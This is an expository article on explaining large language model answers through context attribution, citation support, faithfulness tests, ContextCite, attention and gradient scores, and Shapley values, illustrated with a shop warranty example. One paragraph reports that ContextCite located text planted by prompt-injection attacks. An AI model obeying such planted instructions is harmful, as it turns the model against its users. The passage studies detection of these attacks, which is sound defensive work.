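# Explaining the Outputs of Large Language Models through Attribution, Grounding and Behavioural Tests

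## What it can mean to explain a model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People ask these models about contracts, medicines and products, and the answers usually don't show where their content came from. Explaining an answer means identifying the text it depended on, the evidence that supports it, or the conditions under which it would have been different. An investigator can do much of this without looking inside the network, by checking the answer against documents or by changing the input and running the model again.

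Researchers use the vocabulary of explanation inconsistently. "Attribution", for example, has two unrelated meanings. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) trace these meanings to two research communities that worked separately. One uses the word for building systems that cite documents in support of what they generate, and the other for trying to find the training texts that made a model produce a given output.

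### How a model produces an answer

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The context is everything the model receives for that answer: the instructions, the question, any documents, the conversation up to that point. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, write out token by token. In plain notation:

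P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Suppose that after the words "The warranty lasts" a model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "one" a probability of 0.06. An explanation of one particular answer has to cover both this distribution and the random draw from it. The draw hardly matters when "two" has a probability of 0.9, but if the probability were 0.55, chance would be a real part of why the user saw "two". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the model, which is the network that returns the distribution, from the larger system that a user deals with, which also includes the sampling procedure and any search tools and automatic prompts.

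The probabilities depend on the context and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights hold a good deal of factual content, so a model can name the capital of France when its context contains only the question. This stored content is the model's parametric memory. It is hard to update and inspect, and Lewis, Perez and colleagues proposed supplementing it with documents that people can read and replace in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

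In their method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. It picks the closest few. The system joins each chosen chunk to the question and passes the combined text to a generator, in this case BART, a model with 400 million parameters. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the final probability of an answer is the sum of its probabilities given each chunk, weighted by how well that chunk matched the question. Later systems commonly place several passages together in the context of a general-purpose model, but the principle is the same. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, still defines RAG as generation conditioned on both the query and the retrieved document.

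Having a passage in the context does not guarantee that the answer came from it, so the survey is too quick when it also describes the resulting answers as grounded and explainable. In the original experiments on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. A system that could only copy spans from its documents would have scored zero in those cases.

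A model can draw on both memory and context even within a single sentence. When the same system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one document dominated the weighting at the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*. After that, the weighting over documents flattened out, as if no particular document mattered any longer. Lewis and colleagues then gave BART the opening "The Sun" without any documents, and it completed the title. The documents seem to have influenced which book the system chose, and the model's parameters supplied the rest of the title.

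How a model chooses between its memory and the supplied passages varies with the model and the instructions. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) calls this choice "arbitration". *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model was told to answer only from the supplied passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 trials. With no passages, and necessarily a different instruction, it got 83.7% right. Retrieval can also do harm without such an instruction. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) documents questions that models answered correctly from memory but got wrong once retrieval was switched on.

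### One answer, three questions

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a shop's website how long the warranty lasts, and the retriever puts three passages into the context. The warranty passage reads, "The warranty runs for two years from the date of purchase." The shipping passage gives delivery times, and the returns passage gives the 30-day limit for sending goods back. The assistant answers that the warranty lasts two years.

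Which passage led to the answer is a question about the model. To settle it, we have to intervene by deleting a passage, running the model again and comparing the results. If deleting the warranty passage lowers the probability of "two years" from 0.9 to 0.1, and deleting either of the other passages barely changes it, then the warranty passage led to the answer.

A reader can tell which passage supports the answer without knowing anything about language models. Comparing the answer with the three passages is enough to see that the warranty passage supports it.

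Explaining an answer can mean identifying a change to the input that would have changed the answer, and there are many such changes. Writing "three years" into the warranty passage would probably change it, and so would asking about returns. An instruction to refuse all questions about warranties would also change it, although that instruction is not a source.

Usually all of these inquiries lead back to the warranty passage, which may be why people easily treat them as one. Their results differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the passage instead reads, "The warranty runs for one year. Customers can buy a second year at checkout." The assistant still answers "two years", having run the two sentences together. Deleting the passage removes that answer, so the passage led to it, but nothing in the context supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact of this kind to explain why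 they look for causes. Their method, ContextCite, estimates causes by deleting many random selections of sentences. A search for support finds nothing here, which is a useful warning but doesn't show where the error arose. Searching for the cause locates the misread passage, so somebody can then correct the answer or reword the passage. Asking what would change the answer gives further information, since deleting only the sentence about the second year might well restore "one year".

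The opposite mismatch, where a passage supports the answer but doesn't influence it, is harder to notice. This would happen with the original passages if the manufacturer's manual was in the training data and the model would have answered "two years" with an empty context. The warranty passage would fully support the answer, but deleting it would change nothing. A customer who clicked on the citation would find exactly what the assistant promised, and no check of the text would show that the passage had not affected the answer.

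Even here the passage may have some influence on the answer. If the shop edits it to "three years", the model may well answer "three". The answer can therefore stay the same when the passage is removed but change when it is rewritten, so a claim about what would have changed an answer is incomplete unless it specifies the change.

This mismatch is not rare. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares claims that came from memory with claims that came from the supplied text. When asked without the context, models produced the stated value for 33% to 84% of the memory claims, depending on the model, and for 10% to 60% of the claims attributed to the context. Models could therefore have produced a fair share of the claims attributed to the context without reading it. When the passage was supplied, the signals that the study measured mostly failed to distinguish the two kinds of claim.

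### Causal and supporting attribution

Worledge and colleagues define the contrasting sorts of attribution in terms of an evaluator, a rule that scores a pair consisting of a part of the output, such as the claim "two years", and a candidate source. The sort of attribution depends on which evaluator is used.

Supporting attribution, also called corroborative attribution, compares the content of the claim with the content of the source. A strict rule requires the same words in both. Other rules accept a fair paraphrase, or require that the claim, read in the light of the question, follow from the source (textual entailment). None of these rules depends on the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it, and a source written after the model was trained can still support its answer.

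Causal attribution, which they call contributive, compares what the model did with what it would have done without the source. Their formal definition concerns training data and compares the model with a second one trained on everything except the text in question. An appendix extends the idea to the context by comparing the model's output with what it would have been if the passage had been left out. This takes only one extra run, whereas the training-data comparison requires training another model. For a large model, that is too expensive to do for one answer, so researchers approximate it.

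Researchers must also choose what counts as a different output. Most work on training data measures the change in the model's loss, which rises as the model finds the original answer less probable. Worledge and colleagues point out that loss does not measure meaning, and propose asking whether the new output still supports the original claim. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain text, that text made no difference to the content. If it would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the text contributed, because the precise figure is gone. By the same rule, an assistant that switches from "two years" to "24 months" when a passage is removed has not changed its answer, even if the original wording has become far less probable.

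Some purposes need both kinds of attribution. A model has memorised a text only if its output matches the text word for word and the text influenced that output, since the same words may appear in many other places. A lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a model wants to know whether the clauses agree with local law, which is a question of support, and whether they derive from contracts written for another state, which is a question of cause. Citations also need both kinds, because a cited source may support the statement next to it without having influenced the model. Citation faithfulness means that the source did influence the model.

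### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the customer asks the assistant why it answered "two years", and it replies that the warranty passage gives that term. The reply is convincing, but it is false as an account of what happened if the model would have answered "two years" without any passages. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

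Jacovi and Goldberg rule out measuring faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. A rater sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the model's process, and if she understood the process she would not need the explanation. She can only compare the explanation with the way a sensible person would have reached the answer, which measures plausibility. An answer key written by experts has the same defect, because it records what the model ought to have relied on. In the case of the misread warranty passage, a faithful explanation would point to the sentence about buying a second year, because the model based its answer on that sentence. Raters would probably mark the explanation down, since the sentence is a bad reason for the answer.

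Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation also does not show whether the explanation is faithful to what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are by design unconnected to what the model relied on.

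The argument excludes only judgements based on how an explanation looks. People still have to design tests and read the results. The claims in an explanation have consequences that can be tested. If a highlight marks "two years" in the warranty passage as decisive, erasing those words should change the answer, and erasing the words marked as unimportant should not. Jacovi and Goldberg, who describe erasure tests without endorsing them, note that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. That assumption fails when two passages repeat the same fact.

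They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a long enough search will find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. It is more useful to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or range of inputs.

### Mechanisms and general tendencies

Deleting the warranty passage can show that it mattered, but not what steps the network took from its words to the token "two". A mechanistic explanation describes those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, follows the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and the way these are organised. In a language model, the work often starts with circuit discovery, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural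 Networks* (2026) describes as finding the smallest part of the computation responsible for a behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal account that runs from input to output without gaps and that an experiment could refute. They also require it to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. One procedure might copy whichever number follows the word "warranty", and another might compare all the durations in the context and choose among them, yet both would print "two years". Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about such steps from behaviour alone, and about how much more trust, if any, evidence from inside the network deserves.

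So far the thing to explain has been one answer to one customer. The shop may care more about a tendency, for instance whether its assistant favours whichever passage comes first. The position paper *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* sorts the field along this line, into explanations of a single generation and explanations of a model as a whole. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, define the single-case sort, which they call local, in mathematical terms. Write f for the model and x for the input. A local explanation is a simpler function g that behaves like f for inputs close to x, chosen to make the following sum as small as possible:

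(mismatch between f and g near x) + λ × (complexity of g)

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. For the warranty answer, the inputs "near x" could be versions of the context with one or more passages missing, and g could be a list with one weight per passage. These weights apply only near x, so they don't show that the assistant generally relies on warranty passages or that it would handle a longer warranty document the same way.

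A general tendency also doesn't establish how an assistant produced a particular answer. An assistant that follows its passages in 95% of tests may still have drawn on memory in the case that led to a complaint. Establishing a tendency requires testing many deliberately varied contexts, with the passages shuffled and the wording changed, and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

### What each method needs

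An investigator's access to a model determines which of these explanations they can obtain. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that many models are too large to run locally or can be reached only through a company's text interface. This rules out methods that need the weights or quantities computed from them. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 methods by access and scope. All ten that work without access to the model's internals explain single outputs, and every method listed as explaining general behaviour needs that access. This pattern is probably due partly to which methods the survey includes, since planned tests over many inputs can reveal a general tendency from text alone.

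Access to token probabilities falls between access to the text alone and access to the weights. Some interfaces return these probabilities. When an interface does not, an investigator can estimate the probability of an answer by running the same input repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears. With a hundred independent runs, an estimate near 0.9 has a margin of error of about six percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to detect a passage whose removal lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, but not one whose removal lowers it from 0.90 to 0.88.

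The table sets out the main methods. The access column gives the least that each method needs in its usual form.

| Method | Question it answers | Access | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context attribution by ablation | Which parts of the context led to this answer? | Token probabilities, or text with repeated runs | Removing the top-scoring passage leaves the probability of the answer unchanged |
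| Training-data attribution | Which training texts led the model to this answer? | Weights and training data | A model retrained without those texts gives the same answer with the same probability |
| Citation with a support check | Which source backs this statement? | Text only | A careful reader finds that the statement does not follow from the source |
| Counterfactual inputs and behavioural tests | What change of input would have changed the answer? | Text only | The change makes no difference over repeated runs, or an irrelevant change makes just as much |
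| Self-explanation | What reason does the model give for its answer? | Text only | Altering the stated reason leaves the answer as it was, or a factor left unmentioned turns out to decide it |
| Mechanistic explanation | Which internal computation produced the answer? | Weights and internal activations | Intervening on the named components does not have the predicted effect |

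## Finding which parts of the prompt an answer depends on

Deleting the warranty passage to see whether "two years" becomes less probable is an ablation. An investigator splits the context into sources, which can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. She removes one or more of them and gives the model the remaining context with the same question and the original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, because a single pass through the network gives the probability of each token in the original one, and so of the whole answer, under the shortened context.

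Suppose that "two years" has a probability of 0.90 when all three passages are present. Removing them one at a time might give these results:

| Passage removed | Probability of "two years" | Log-odds | Score (fall in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | |
| 1 (warranty) | 0.20 | −1.39 | 3.6 |
| 2 (shipping) | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.2 |
| 3 (returns) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. For p = 0.90, that is ln 9, or about 2.20. Log-odds are a better scale than probability because the same change in probability matters more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A fall from 0.50 to 0.48 barely changes the chance of some other answer, whereas a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 triples it. Both are falls of two percentage points, but in log-odds they are 0.08 and 1.1.

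This procedure, called leave-one-out, measures the exact effect of removing one source, but only while everything else stays in place. A source with a duplicate elsewhere in the context will score near zero, because the copy still supplies the same information. The procedure also needs a separate run for each source. That is manageable for three passages, but the Wikipedia articles in one dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 166 sentences on average, and the longest had 872.

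### ContextCite

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many sentences at a time. For each run, a program in effect tosses a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether it stays. It notes which sentences stayed and the log-odds of the original answer. After enough runs it fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences present:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

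Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and likewise for the rest of the d sentences. The constant b is the predicted log-odds with an empty context. Each weight w is the amount its sentence adds to the log-odds, and serves as that sentence's attribution score. For the warranty answer, b = −1.6 with weights of 3.6, 0.2 and 0 reproduces the table. The formula also predicts a probability of 0.17 if the warranty and shipping passages are both missing, so running that combination would test whether the effects are additive.

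With 98 sentences and only 32 runs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the results equally well. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that makes the following sum as small as possible:

mean squared prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, which is sensible if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement at least twofold, and they found few relevant sentences even in long contexts. When few sentences are relevant, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number. Doubling a context from 98 to 196 sentences raises log d by only about 15%.

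In the example with 98 sentences and 32 runs, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica. The answer depended almost entirely on two of the sentences. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

The same runs can explain any part of the answer. To explain one statement, the program multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, given the context, the question and the answer so far. Scores for different statements are on different scales, because a long sentence has many tokens whose probabilities can all fall. In a news summary about a fraud inquiry, the top source scored 34.3. When the model named the political party of Robert Askin, a former premier of New South Wales, the top source scored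 only 0.04, even though that source states the party. The model may have known the party from training, or it may have been able to infer it from other sentences in the article, but the score doesn't show which.

### Checking the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring sources together:

ln P(answer | full context) − ln P(answer | context without the top k sources)

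In the warranty example with k = 1, the drop is ln 0.90 − ln 0.20, or 1.5. A method that ranked the shipping passage first would get a drop of only 0.02. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out tries deleting each passage on its own and picks the one whose deletion causes the largest drop.

The linear datamodeling score tests the whole list of scores. For each ablation in a fresh random set, it adds up the scores of the sources that stayed in. It then compares these sums with the actual probabilities, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the scores put all the ablations in the right order.

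The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The datasets contain questions about individual Wikipedia articles, questions that require combining several documents, and news stories to summarise. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and simple text similarity on both measures, and it improved further with up to 256 runs. It also performed best in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. ContextCite can beat leave-one-out when k is 3 or 5 because the sentences that matter most individually may not matter most as a group. It also beat Kernel SHAP, an estimator of Shapley values (a way of sharing credit by averaging over combinations of sources), most clearly when there were few runs.

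Both measures define importance as the effect of deletion, which is also what ContextCite fits, so the comparison with attention and gradients partly favoured ContextCite. I think this definition is still right for a causal question. A more serious worry is that deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a context that places John in Boston, then Charlie in New York, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, and the remaining text makes a false claim. Single words depend on their neighbours even more than sentences do, which may be why ContextCite predicted the effects of ablations less well when it used words as sources. A reader can check the scores for a particular answer by holding back a few ablations from the fitting and computing the linear datamodeling score on them.

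Attribution of this kind can help a model check and improve its answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B checked its own answers much better when given only the top-scoring sources than when given the full context. It also answered more accurately when it regenerated the answers from those sources alone. This is a little surprising, because the same sources led to the original answers, including the wrong ones. The model had probably often found the right sentences but misread them amid the irrelevant text.

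ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to obey. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 that an algorithm had optimised, so the paper's general claim of more than 95% is too high. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right and the refusal had probably been mislabelled as a successful attack.

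### Attention and gradients

Explaining an answer with 32 ablations takes 32 times as much compute as producing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel. Attention and gradient scores take far less compute because they need only one or two passes over the unaltered context.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain units called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information the head copies from each. The simplest attention score for a source averages the weights over all heads and layers and sums them over the source's tokens. The model computes these weights anyway to produce the answer.

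A large attention weight shows that a head copied a lot from a position, but not that the copied information changed the answer. The position may also hold information that earlier layers brought in from elsewhere. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to track this mixing, but ContextCite outperformed it too. The simple average of attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. A user would have to run ablations to find out whether the average works well on their model.

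A gradient measures how fast the log-probability of the answer would change if the numbers that represent a token shifted slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every token, and its size becomes the token's score. But a slight shift can have a very different effect from a deletion. When a model is almost certain of an answer, small changes to the warranty passage may have hardly any effect, even though removing the passage would change the answer.

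Ablations can also show which attention heads are useful for attribution. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by some of the researchers behind ContextCite, presents AT2, which uses ablations to learn how to weight the heads so that their attention predicts the effect of deleting a source. The ablations are run only once per model, and attributing each later answer requires only its attention weights.

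*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) selects heads differently, for long documents that mix text and images. It takes 90 questions with labelled evidence, replaces the evidence with material from another document, and keeps the heads whose attention to that place falls most. On Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from Alibaba, attribution took 2.2 seconds on average, against 15.7 seconds when the same model wrote out its evidence. The replacement shows that a head responds to what the evidence contains, but it doesn't measure whether the head changed the answer, though the paper describes the selection as causal. Because the labels mark evidence that supports the answer, the method does supporting attribution with signals from inside the model.

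### Leave-one-out with fewer calls

Gradients also underlie a recent attempt to make leave-one-out affordable with a mathematical guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, replace deletion with a dial for each token, which runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (switched off). They turn a token down by gradually masking the attention paid to it. Any measured quantity φ, such as the log-probability of the answer, then becomes a smooth function of the dials, and they can expand it as a Taylor series around the full prompt:

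φ(token i off) = φ(all tokens on) + first-order term for i + second-order term for i + …

The first-order term is a gradient, which one backward pass computes exactly for every token. Gradient attribution uses only this term, so its error is the sum of the remaining terms. Computing all the later coefficients is infeasible, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a billion entries at third order alone, but leave-one-out needs only one entry per token at each order. The algorithm estimates these entries from how the gradient changes along random directions that involve all the tokens at once. It discards the most extreme results and averages the rest over many directions, so that the contributions of the other tokens average out. It then switches off the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable, one at a time, and measures the effect directly.

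With a probability of 99%, every estimate has an error of at most order ε after a number of calls that grows as

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The number of calls doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, though a longer prompt makes each call slower. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

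The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the terms of the series to shrink very quickly. Some ways of turning a token down don't satisfy it. The evidence that language models do satisfy it comes from a small retrieval task on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run and needs the model's weights. I would treat the result as a theoretical advance that has not yet been shown to work on the systems people use. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, even accurate estimates will understate the importance of duplicate sources.

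### Models that return only text

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses bandit methods, which choose each trial based on the results of earlier ones and so can concentrate on promising sources. Its method works with commercial APIs that return token probabilities along with the text. The experiments ran ContextCite on a local machine instead, on the grounds that it needs the model's full output distributions. ContextCite's regression, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it, uses only the probability of the original answer, but an API may not report that probability for an answer the caller supplies.

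When an interface returns only text, one can estimate the probability of an answer under each ablation by running the model repeatedly and counting how often that exact answer appears. With 32 ablations and a hundred runs of each, explaining one answer would take 3,200 generated answers. Counting exact matches also fails for anything longer than a phrase, because the model will rarely write the same sentence twice.

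Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, move nearly all of this work to a training phase. Their method, ESCI, starts from a large collection of prompts and the target model's responses, split into sentences. It trains a surrogate to assign a low number, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second small network then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with a given output sentence and the rejected ones have high energy. After training, ESCI explains an answer without calling the target model. The two networks have about 181 million parameters in total, a small fraction of the size of the models they explain.

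The surrogate's accuracy depends on which mismatched pairs it is trained on. When it learned only to distinguish GPT-4o-Mini's responses from those of people and other models, it learned to recognise style. It then chose the true source over a distractor on the same topic 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Training it mainly on mismatched fragments of prompts and responses raised this to 95%.

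For GPT-4o-Mini's answers to questions on general topics, medicine and law, ESCI's top choice was in 75% of cases among the sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated most important. This agreement is evidence only that ESCI's choices are plausible. On biographies written from lists of facts, ESCI's top choice was among leave-one-out's highest scorers 58% of the time. Leave-one-out's top choice was among ESCI's only 26% of the time, partly because ESCI selects fewer sentences.

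A causal check is possible with text alone. Rezaee and colleagues run the target model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the rejected ones, then measure how well each response preserves the original statement. They call the difference between the two scores the faithfulness gap. If the gap is zero, the selected sentences mattered no more than the rejected ones.

They describe ESCI as observational, which is a limitation for the warranty answer. ESCI learns which prompt sentences usually go with which output sentences. It would very probably select the warranty passage for "two years" even if the assistant had answered from parametric memory, because it never runs the assistant without that passage.

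### Answers that depend on earlier output

Every method so far has trouble when later parts of an answer depend on earlier parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the context contains the year of birth. ContextCite scores the second sentence given the first, which already states the year. Deleting the source therefore makes no difference, and its score is near zero even though the second sentence plainly derives from it. This problem is the norm for models that write out long reasoning before answering.

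*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a framework called CAGE. It applies an existing attribution method to each sentence the model wrote, scoring the influence of both the prompt and the earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to one. It then multiplies the influences along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

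Suppose the customer mentions that she bought the product in March 2025, and the assistant replies, "The warranty lasts two years. It therefore ends in March 2027." The second sentence might get 0.3 of its influence directly from her question, 0.1 from the warranty passage and 0.6 from the first sentence. The first sentence might get 0.9 from the warranty passage and 0.1 from the question. The warranty passage's total influence on the second sentence is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the question's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, whereas direct influence alone would rank the question above the passage.

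Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with five underlying attribution methods. On arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the share of necessary sentences that receive roughly an equal portion of the credit. With one deletion-based method on Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44. Across all combinations it rose by 40% on average, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. Coverage measures how well the scores match what a competent solver would need. The model may have solved the problem some other way, so the 40% is not a gain in faithfulness, although the abstract presents it as one. Their deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. These delete prompt sentences in order of score and track how fast the probability of the answer falls. CAGE did better in all 80 of the main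 comparisons in these tests, with smaller average gains of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets.

Because the scaling makes the influences on every sentence add up to one, the prompt always gets all the credit, even for a statement that came entirely from parametric memory. ContextCite, by contrast, can return weights near zero. Removing negative scores also hides any passage that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz defend the constraints as necessary to keep the totals stable, and their faithfulness scores got worse without the constraints.

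In conversations with an agent, a model that calls tools and acts over many turns, the chain can be much longer. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on a health reason the customer gave five turns earlier and an insurance field in a much older tool result, which the assistant had combined in an intermediate turn. Ordinary attribution instead points to the turn just before the claim, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. They call this failure provenance collapse, because the original source scores low once a later turn has included its content.

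The Tokengeist method works backwards from a claim. It scores all the preceding turns with an existing attribution method, keeps up to three, and repeats the process on each. A branch ends when it reaches a turn written by the user. When it reaches a tool result, Tokengeist goes back to the call that requested it and traces where the details in that call came from. By default, the search goes back up to eight steps, and each step back through an assistant turn requires at least one more pass through a model.

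To test it, Tang and colleagues assembled 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, with a reference graph of dependencies for each. On the larger and harder of the two datasets, averaged attention from Llama-3.1-8B found 19% of the original sources when applied once and 89% when applied through Tokengeist. The F1 score for individual links, which penalises wrong ones, also rose from 20 to 53 out of 100, which suggests that the gain did not come only from returning more turns.

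Much of the gain in finding sources comes from the backward search itself. When attention was replaced with plain text similarity, which doesn't measure the model's behaviour, the share of sources found still rose from 40% to 77%, although most of the links between turns were wrong. The reference graphs can't establish what the model relied on either, because they only record where information could be found earlier in the conversation. Language models drew the graphs, and people reviewed a sample and settled the worst disagreements.

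The conversations in that dataset came from GPT-4.1, whose attention weights are not public, so the tests used the attention of small open models reading the transcript. This can show a reviewer where a wrong booking number first entered a conversation, but not which turns GPT-4.1 depended on. To show that, the attributing model has to be the one that wrote the text. Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on conversations it had regenerated itself. On the smaller set of claims whose sources survived the regeneration, the share of original sources found rose from 31% to 89%.

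## Duplicate evidence and facts the model already knows

A passage that supports an answer can score near zero in an ablation because the same fact is also in another passage or in the model's parametric memory. An investigator can delete the duplicate only if it is in the context.

### Two identical warranty passages

Suppose the retriever returns the warranty passage twice, once from the product page and once from the help pages. "Two years" has a probability of 0.90 (log-odds 2.2) with either or both copies, and 0.10 (log-odds −2.2) with neither. Leave-one-out removes one copy at a time. The probability stays at 0.90 because the other copy is still there, so each copy gets a score of zero. Someone reading those scores would think the answer didn't depend on the warranty passage, although removing both copies would lower its probability to 0.10.

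The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this by starting from an empty context and adding sources one at a time:

Shapley value of a source = average, over all orders, of (log-odds just after adding it − log-odds just before)

Two copies can be added to the context in two orders. The first copy added raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, a gain of 4.4, and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (4.4 + 0)/2 = 2.2. The sources' values always add up to the difference in log-odds between the full context and the empty one.

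Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a run for every combination of sources, or 1,024 runs for ten passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the Shapley value to retrieved documents and finds the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of them. It also notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap, so duplicates are common.

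A linear formula fitted to random ablations, as in ContextCite, divides the credit in the same way. The four combinations of keeping or removing each copy occur equally often. Without the LASSO penalty, a copy's weight is the average log-odds when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The log-odds are always 2.2 when the copy is present, but average zero when it is absent, because they are 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half. Each copy's weight is therefore 2.2, and the constant b is −1.1. The penalty lowers both weights by 2λ.

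The linear fit matches the Shapley value exactly only for two copies. With four, the Shapley value gives each copy 1.1, a total of 4.4, while the linear fit gives each 0.55, a total of 2.2. A random half of the context nearly always contains at least one of the four copies, so the fit has few samples in which the fact is missing. A fact that a document repeats many times can therefore seem unimportant, and the penalty may then remove it.

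An equal split also doesn't show that two passages are duplicates. In each of these cases the probability is 0.10 with neither passage and 0.90 with both:

| Relation between the passages | Probability with only one | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value, or unpenalised linear weight, of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.90 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Each adds its own evidence | 0.50 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
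| The answer needs both | 0.10 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Computing leave-one-out scores as well as the split scores distinguishes the three cases. How well the linear formula fits the model also helps to distinguish them. For the duplicates, the formula predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither copy, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, whereas the model gives 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90.

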